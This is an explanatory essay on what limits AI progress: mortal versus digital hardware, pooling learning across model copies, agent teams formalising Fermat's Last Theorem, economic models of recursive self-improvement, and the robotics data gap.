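Hinton acknowledges that digital computers, which make a model immortal, "require high energy and precise fabrication", because every machine has to get the same result from the same weights. Analog hardware could save power by exploiting the physical quirks of each device, but the settings it learned would then work only on that device.

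Mortal hardware would also need another way to learn. Most networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of every step in the calculation, which nobody has for a device whose physical quirks haven't been measured. In a 2022 paper, Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer of a network learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained this way reached an error rate of 1.36% after 60 passes through the data. Backpropagation needs about 20 passes to do as well. In a later talk, Hinton says that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

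An old analog machine could still pass on its knowledge if a new one learned to imitate its outputs. Hinton compares this to education, which he calls slow and painful. A LessWrong user, the gears to ascension (2023, in *Hinton*), suggests first scanning the old chip, then transferring its settings approximately and correcting the result through imitation. If that worked, engineers could make close but inexact copies of mortal hardware. Brains are much harder to scan than chips, so the suggestion doesn't yet help people.

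### Matching weights and fast links

Averaging the weights of different copies works only if those weights correspond. Suppose two developers separately train networks to recognise animals. In one network, the first neuron responds to cats and the second to dogs, while in the other the roles are reversed. Both networks work well, but in a network made by averaging their weights, each neuron responds partly to cats and partly to dogs.

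In 2016, Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on different examples, and averaged their weights. The average performed better than either network when both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either when they had started from different ones. OpenAI's models therefore can't pool weights with Anthropic's. Different models can still learn from each other's outputs, much as people do, although models read and write faster.

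Pooling also needs fast links. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 trillion bytes. Sending that much data through a single data-centre network card takes about 40 seconds. At 262 million bits a second, which The New York Times gives as the typical download rate in an American home, it takes 17 hours. Developers therefore put their chips in the same building and spread the traffic over thousands of links.

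The copies can also exchange changes less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight groups of chips, which worked separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The results were as good as when the groups exchanged changes at every step, with 500 times less communication. Slow links are therefore a weaker obstacle than the 17-hour figure suggests, at least for small models.

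### Learning from use

Hinton's description fits training much better than everyday use. Millions of people give work to copies of the same model, but most deployed models don't update their weights from that work. If one copy finds a misplaced column in a firm's accounts on Monday, another copy working on those accounts on Tuesday will have to find it again, unless somebody has given it a note.

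With continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights as it worked. One obstacle is forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it forgot the first, because the new training overwrote the weights that the old answers depended on. Ordinary training avoids this by mixing all kinds of data, but one customer's work is rarely so varied.

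Users can also teach a model things its owner doesn't want. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after people on Twitter got it to post abuse. If copies pooled such lessons, they would affect every user. A model trained on one customer's files might also reveal their contents to another customer, and developers would have to repeat their pre-release tests as the weights changed.

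Some companies have found narrow uses where these risks are manageable. In 2017 Google began testing a phone keyboard that improves its word suggestions by pooling what different phones learn. Each phone uses what its owner types to compute a change to the model, then sends Google that change instead of the text. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

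In late 2026, the leading general-purpose models still come in numbered versions, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Developers can train a new version on records of what earlier ones did, so lessons from use may reach the weights after weeks or months. In the meantime, AI agents store what they learn as text in notes and databases. People can read these notes and delete any that are wrong. But a copy has to reread them for each new task, and some skills are hard to write down.

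The lack of continual learning probably limits AI systems now, because a model that remembered its work would be more useful to the firm using it. People don't have this limit. An accountant who finds a misplaced column in a spreadsheet on Monday, for example, still knows about it on Tuesday.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could get some of the benefit of pooling by giving one specialist model many lifetimes of simulated or replayed experience, then starting as many copies of it as they need. This would work best for jobs that a simulation can represent well.

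### A thousand copies and one theorem

Copies can also gain a lot by working in parallel without pooling weights. In August 2026, dozens of agents running a Claude model produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 129 pages in 1995, and the agents had to spell out every step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

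The job took 11 days. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines and about six billion tokens, and that the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second without pause would have needed almost two years to produce that many tokens. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician holds a five-year grant for the same task.

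The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph linking each theorem to the smaller ones it depends on. Any agent could use the graph to look up what was ready to prove. Each theorem also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse one another's results. The agents faced much the same coordination problem as human teams and solved it with the same kind of tool.

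Copies of one model might also share their mistakes. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time, but that falls to 80% if the five are copies that always err together.

The Fermat agents fell somewhere between these cases. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes an agent that, on the third day, planned a proof that relied on a false claim about denominators. Another agent pointed out the mistake, and the first dropped its plan. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before any of them worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. A copy that approaches a problem separately may avoid a mistake that comes from one agent's particular line of reasoning.

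A false belief stored in the weights is harder to catch, because every copy starts with it. Lean rejected any faulty proof, whichever agent wrote it, which protected the project from such errors. A team of copies that gives legal advice has no comparable check, so the number of copies is a poor guide to how reliable its advice is.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second run with a newer model and 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping. The agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them, so they used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They completed a proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens, and the proof was one-seventh as long as the original.

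This second run doesn't isolate the effect of a larger team, because the agents also had a better model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 results from the first proof. They also worked much more slowly than their number would allow. At 100 tokens a second each, 1,000 agents could write the two billion tokens in less than six hours. They must have spent most of the remaining time on other things, such as running Lean's checks or waiting for one another's results.

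Copying helped most clearly with recruitment. Few mathematicians know both Wiles's proof and Lean, and training another takes years. Anthropic could start a thousand agents that all had the necessary background. But once the agents started work, they learned of another agent's discovery only if that agent wrote it down.

### Knowledge that outlives people

Human culture also preserves knowledge after people die, so some people consider the difference between humans and AI copies one of degree. On this view, scientists are like copies that pool what they learn very slowly. Griffiths's account of culture as a shared search through hypotheses supports the comparison. The Fermat agents also relied on human culture, since they followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib, a library of formal proofs that volunteers had assembled.

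How much culture loses depends on how much a person knows. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts an upper bound on the brain's capacity at about 10^14 synapses with 5 bits each. Conveying that much at 10 bits a second would take 1.6 million years. The estimate on Bostrom's list puts an adult's long-term memory at only about a billion bits, which would take just over three years of nonstop talking to convey. If the lower figure is right, a teacher with a long career could in principle pass on most of what she knows.

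Few people write down all the reasoning behind their conclusions. Around 1637, Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of his theorem, which the margin was too narrow to contain. Mathematicians now believe that his proof was wrong, but he left no record of it and nobody can ask him what it was. The owner of an AI system could restart a saved copy, with its working notes, and ask it how it reached a conclusion.

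Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a culture of advanced AI systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture, which has to pass through "low bandwidth bottlenecks".

People and AI systems can both pass on knowledge. Their speed differs in degree, but the process differs in kind because a human recipient always has to learn what the other person knew. A new copy of a model has the original's skills as soon as it starts, and a copy that receives an averaged change benefits from data it has never read. No school or company can do either for its members, even with unlimited money. In late 2026, though, operators use copying far more than pooling once a model is in service.

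## How far and how fast AI systems can improve themselves

Copying a model lets its owner do more work at once, but doesn't make the model more capable. The second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took far fewer tokens than the first partly because Anthropic had built a better model in the meantime. AI systems now do much of the work of building such models. If each version speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. It could also relax the other limits on AI, because better designs may need less power, less data or fewer chips.

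"Self-improvement" is a loose term, since no leading model redesigns itself while it runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats a developer's models, researchers, chips and tests as a single system that builds its own successors. People can remain part of that system.

### What an AI system could change

An AI system could help to change its code, its training data, its weights, the chips it runs on, or the way a group of agents divides its work. Genewein and colleagues sort these changes into three routes, each with a human counterpart:

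| Route | What changes in AI | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Code, network designs and chips | Genes |
| Memetic | Training data, notes and software tools, and through them the weights of later models | Teaching, books and tools |
| Cooperative | How agents divide their work | Specialised jobs |

A human genome changes only from one generation to the next, roughly every 25 years. A child has about 70 new mutations, which arise at random and mostly make no difference. An AI system's training program plays a similar role to the genome, but a developer can choose which line to change, try the change on a small model within hours, and undo it if it doesn't help. Genewein and colleagues therefore think such changes could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for humans since our species appeared.

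People have become more capable mainly through the other two routes, which leave the brain's design unchanged. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to hunt or farm for his food, even with every physics book available.

AI systems can improve without a new design too. AlphaZero's program stayed the same throughout its training. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have chosen without searching. Training then adjusted the network to favour those moves before any search, which made the next search stronger. It is less clear how much AI systems gain from specialising, because most specialised agents today are the same general model given different instructions.

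Some improvements also take effect sooner than others. An agent can use another agent's notes immediately. A better training program helps only after someone has trained a new model with it, and a better chip design helps only after a factory has made the chip.

### What AI systems contribute now

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite this saving as an example of AI advancing AI research.

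The two percentages imply that the kernel took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. Halving the time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues expect AI to produce growth spurts for this reason (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Progress is fast while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when those parts approach their best possible performance or when the remaining parts limit overall progress.

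Anthropic has since published company-wide figures in its stock-market filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures count code but don't show how useful it was or whether anyone would have bothered to write it by hand.

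Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research and development more broadly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was on a six-level scale.

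By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Claude also rated the work, so the same error of judgment could affect both the work and its rating.

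AI can do a large share of the work without making research much faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August Risk Report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. If engineers produce 45 times as much code and research is less than twice as fast, something other than writing code must be limiting the research.

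The need to check code may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported earlier in the year that human review had become a bottleneck. Deciding what to try next may be another limit. Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude and a human researcher chose at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with about half for 2025 models.

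AI is further ahead at repeating research that people have already designed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. In November 2026, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* reported that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration imminent.

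### When progress feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this doesn't follow. Even fully automated research could slow down if each discovery takes much more work than the last.

Economists use r for the number of times AI software's efficiency doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Progress then speeds up if the work needed for the next doubling grows more slowly than this workforce, and slows down if it grows faster.

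- If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled, so the work takes 0.71 times as long.
- If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. Twice the workforce needs twice as long.

If the first doubling takes a year, the next four follow at these intervals:

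| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | almost 3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. No real process can do that, so r would have to fall eventually. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth usually flattens out long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows where that would happen in AI research.

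Whitfill and Wu's model separates two reasons why r might be low:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some duplicate one another's work. φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and the lower it is, the faster discoveries become harder to make. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If λ falls to 0.4, r is 0.8 and progress slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". λ could be lower for copies of one model than for people, since copies are more likely to have the same idea.

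### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so economists estimate r from the past. If efficiency and research inputs have both grown steadily, then

r = ln(yearly growth in efficiency) / ln(yearly growth in research inputs)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year and that research inputs, meaning staff and chips, also triple. This makes r equal to 1, exactly on the boundary. But they also list other estimates of software progress, which give very different values if research inputs triple:

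| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training stage, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training stage, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training stage, estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Other published ranges are just as wide. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. A 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that r could be above 1, though Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

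Discoveries can get much harder while r stays above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of research effort, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the study's figures imply an r of only about 0.3.

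Genewein and colleagues think automation could more than make up for the growing difficulty of research. The semiconductor industry took decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers after 15 months at no extra cost, or within hours by taking chips from other work. Adding researchers helps only if progress is limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of experiments.

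AI systems also don't do all the research yet, so r alone can't show whether progress is speeding itself up today. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also account for how much a better model helps its developers. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points also double research productivity, or raise it by 15% per point.

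So far the gain appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimated gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency would make research only about 1.5 times as productive.

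This conclusion depends on r. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, r is 2.1 and a gain of 7% per point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. If Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast, as the company judged in August, the gain was at most about 4% per point, which is too little even if r is 2.1.

These figures are all averages over a period when models changed a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Citing a July statement from OpenAI, they also report that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, but the growth shows that OpenAI found the work worth giving more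 compute.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other preliminary work, and 10% for the final training of its released models. Better software can run more automated researchers on the same chips, but those researchers then compete for chips to test their ideas.

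Whether this stops an acceleration depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. A good researcher can choose experiments more carefully or learn from smaller ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, and vice versa, just as extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other.

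Suppose researchers and compute matter equally at first, and a company then adds AI researchers without adding compute for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, effective research effort grows as follows:

| σ | With 10 times as many researchers | With 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no growth | no growth |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

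When σ is below 1, adding researchers cannot raise research effort beyond a certain limit. An explosion driven by software alone would then require discoveries to become easier as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute was probably a good substitute for researchers. With compute measured in ordinary arithmetic operations, they found a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible.

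They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. This reversed the result. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each operation got cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without those experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that researchers could hardly replace experiments.

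The estimates disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers can learn from small models. If methods that work in small models reliably work in large ones, cheap operations matter most. If some methods show their value only in large models, researchers need experiments that get more expensive with every generation. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which supports the second, more pessimistic assumption. But AI systems doing the research could learn more from each experiment if they were better than people at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

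The data can't settle the matter, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies OpenAI used nine times as much compute for research as for training in 2024. The size of the ratio would not affect either result if the ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on full-size experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years.

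People, like chips, can become a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI labour speeds up the other tasks, but the human tasks soon limit the pace of research. Progress then depends on AI becoming able to do more kinds of task.

Research also needs tests that show which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or go wrong without them, and nobody yet has a general test for abilities beyond the human level. A timer can show whether a kernel runs faster, but measuring whether a model's scientific judgment has improved is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI progress will speed up first in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check the results, while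 other abilities improve more slowly.

### Delays, chips and power

Burtsev compares self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI research, the corresponding number is

R = χa / h

Here a is how strongly a better model raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and h is 2, R is 0.75 and the effect of each improvement dies away over successive models. If better testing raises χ to 0.8, R is 1.2 and the effect grows. Burtsev points out that more money or chips can speed up research without changing R. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement, and a process with R just above 1 may look ordinary at first.

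Each round also takes time, because an improvement has to reach a new model before it can help produce the next improvement. If R is 2 and a round takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however fast the researchers work.

In Burtsev's simulations, progress from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Burtsev chose the inputs to show what different assumptions lead to, not to make forecasts. In every simulation, R eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder as a line of research nears its limit. A new scientific idea could move that limit and start another period of acceleration.

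Another simulation asks what happens if software advances faster than companies can build data centres and supply them with power. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing capacity as human-level AI, and that capacity grows by 28% a year. The software takes about 12 years to get from one level to the other. The outcome depends on how much capacity exists when the software first reaches the human level:

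| Capacity at that point, relative to what human-level AI needs | Years until there is enough for superintelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 10 | Hardware stays ahead of software |
| 2 times | 16 | Hardware delays superintelligence |
| 0.75 times | 20 | Hardware delays both levels |

Capacity is currently growing much faster than 28% a year. At 1.9-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier for data centres short of power, the wait in the middle row would fall from 16 years to about six. At the recent trend of 3.75-fold a year, it would fall to three. But if the software needed less than six months, as in Burtsev's fastest simulation, three years would still be a long delay. The faster software improves, the more likely progress is to be limited by chips and electricity.

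### Two forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on automated firms imagined a company staffed by copies of its best people. At the start of 2026, Patel still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

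Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's earlier *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) argues that automating the researchers would not be enough for a rapid explosion, because AI research needs compute as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil's work with Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu to support the view that a shortage of good training data could hold AI back.

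The two forecasts, 2030 and 2040, are closer than they appear, because full automation requires more than matching experts. AI could equal the best chemists years before machines replace every laboratory technician. Erdil's 20% is also a substantial chance for an event only about two years away.

AI's performance in mathematics is good evidence that it can do the reasoning that research requires, but weaker evidence about how fast AI research would then go. Checking a proof takes very little computing, while testing a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 is right, AI that matches the best researchers could speed up progress enormously. If σ is close to zero, the same AI would speed it up much less, because it would spend most of its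 time waiting for experiments.

### Which limits on self-improvement bind

Research gets harder for both organisms and AI developers, and both have to experiment. A person can study or use better tools, but cannot redesign their brain, test the new design on a thousand copies and keep the best one. Developers can do this with a neural network, as far as their budget allows, which is different in kind from what a single person can do.

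The difference between AI systems and a civilisation is harder to classify. Human science has built on its own results for centuries, as better instruments led to discoveries that led to better instruments. An AI developer's cycle differs in degree because it takes months instead of decades. It also differs in kind, because the developer can copy its AI systems and so turn each gain in software efficiency into more AI researchers straight away.

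People can relax some of the remaining limits. Engineers can shorten the development cycle and build better tests, investors can pay for chips, and governments can slow or speed up construction, but nobody can decide how hard the next discovery will be. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems take over their own development completely but compute still limits the pace.

Writing code no longer seems to limit how fast research moves at Anthropic. If it did, a 45-fold increase in code output would have sped up research far more. The limits now are more likely to be reviewing the code, choosing what to try and running experiments. Better models could ease the shortage of reviewers and good judgment, but they would also produce more ideas to test, which would increase the demand for chips.

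## Bodies, experiments and the pace of the physical world

The physical world could hold AI systems back in two ways. A system without a body might never learn some of what animals learn by moving around, and a system that thinks very fast might still spend most of its time waiting for things to happen. An AI developer can buy more chips to make training experiments finish sooner, but a biologist can't buy anything that makes human cells divide much sooner.

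### Learning with and without a body

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day on a small carousel. One kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode in a basket. Both saw the same striped walls. The kittens that had walked learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and to avoid what looked like a drop. The kittens that had ridden did neither at first, but they caught up after a couple of days of running free.

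A kitten apparently has to connect what it sees with its own movements before it can use sight to guide them. It doesn't follow that reasoning needs a moving body. Children with one form of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never walk, yet tests generally find that their intelligence is normal. They can still look around, ask for things and see how people respond. Language models get most of their training without even that kind of interaction, and they write working programs and prove theorems. But they learned from text written by people with bodies, so their success doesn't show that intelligence could have arisen without bodies.

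A body can also do work that a brain or computer would otherwise have to do. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built a pair of legs that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because their lengths and weights kept the stride regular. Pezzulo and Levin count such use of physical constraints among the features that make organisms flexible. Engineers can design robots to use physical constraints too, so this advantage is not unique to organisms.

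### Moravec's paradox and the robot data gap

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could already do well at intelligence tests and draughts, but giving them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how hard they are. He thought abstract reasoning was so recent that people were still bad at it, so machines could easily overtake them.

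The success of language models suggests that AI is better at reasoning than at handling objects partly because people wrote their reasoning down. People don't write down how hard each finger presses when they pick up an egg, because they don't know. Developers could use text that was already on the internet, but someone has to collect a robot's experience as it happens.

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates the size of the resulting shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. By his estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that train a large model. A robot needs recordings that combine video with the commands sent to its motors, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year of them. Most of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through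 a task such as folding a towel. He calculated that, at that rate, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

Goldberg meant this as a warning about relying on teleoperation, and he does expect general-purpose robots eventually. Data collection has already sped up. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of objects being handled in the real world, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would take another 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, or about 11 years if the pace doubled every year.

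| Source of experience | Years of data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | 100,000 | No robot movements |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 | Exact 3D movements are hard to recover |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 31 | Small beside the text and images |
| Ambi Robotics' parcel machines | 22 | Few kinds of task |
| Largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of, August 2025 | 1 | Needs skilled operators |

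Money could close much of the gap. If teleoperators earned $20 an hour, recording 100,000 years of experience would cost about $17.5 billion in wages, less than the cost of a very large AI data centre. But the recordings would also have to cover enough different objects, homes and tasks, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as much experience as a language model needs text. Generalist's dataset held about as many hours as 17 four-year-olds have spent awake, yet the robots of 2025 still handled unfamiliar objects much more clumsily than a child does. This is partly because robots need more experience than children to learn the same skill, and making more recordings is an expensive way to compensate.

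Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs and letting them collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has machines that sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years. That works out at roughly 520 parcels an hour for each machine, with a few dropped, for a success rate above 99%. The machines achieve this by combining learned skills with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm can reach a parcel. What they learn in sorting then helps them with a related job, stacking. The Robot Report contrasts his view with that of Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who think the approach behind chatbots could soon produce humanoid robots that perform surgery or work as butlers.

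### What robots have learned

General-purpose robot models made clear progress in 2025. In April, Physical Intelligence, a company that builds such models, showed π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from sources such as other kinds of robot and the web. In July, the Toyota Research Institute reported that a model trained on about 1,700 hours of varied robot data could learn new tasks with a third to a fifth of the data needed to train from scratch. Both results suggest that robots can reuse experience from other tasks, which makes a data gap of 100,000 years look easier to close.

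In November, Physical Intelligence let a newer model, π*0.6, learn from its own attempts as well as from human corrections. This more than doubled its successes per hour on some of its hardest tasks. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time at most of the tasks the company tested, which included assembling boxes.

A 90% success rate is impressive for a robot, but it would be poor for a human barista. If a job has 20 steps and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake 82% of the time. At 90% a step, that falls to 12%. A language model that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and try again, but a robot that drops a glass has to clean up the pieces first.

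Simulation can replace some of this practice. A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at normal speed produces 11 years of experience a day. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology, whose controller had learned to fly in simulation, beat champion human pilots in a race in Abu Dhabi. According to Goldberg, simulated practice works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects. The contact between a gripper and a glass depends on microscopic roughness and tiny changes in shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) again cites friction and touch as reasons why robotics has not had its own "ChatGPT moment".

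### Can a machine form concepts from raw experience?

People developed ideas such as force over many generations by watching and handling things, proposing explanations and testing them. A language model learns these ideas ready-made from text, so it may be unable to go beyond them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that getting past this abstraction barrier would take "grounded concept discovery", which means finding new, stable concepts in raw sensory data.

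This hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner's paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), which is mainly about consciousness. Lerchner argues that physical processes are continuous, so a computer manipulates symbols only because someone has decided which physical states count as which symbol. In his view, only an agent that has experiences can make that decision. Even if he is right about consciousness, the argument needs another step before it applies to discovery. A concept is useful to science if it helps to predict what will happen. A network connected to a camera might find such concepts whether or not it experiences anything, but experiments would have to show that it can.

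Experiments so far have given mixed results. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict accurately where a planet would go next. When they adapted it to predict the force on each planet, the predicted forces didn't follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned many rules of thumb for continuing orbits rather than a single concept of gravity.

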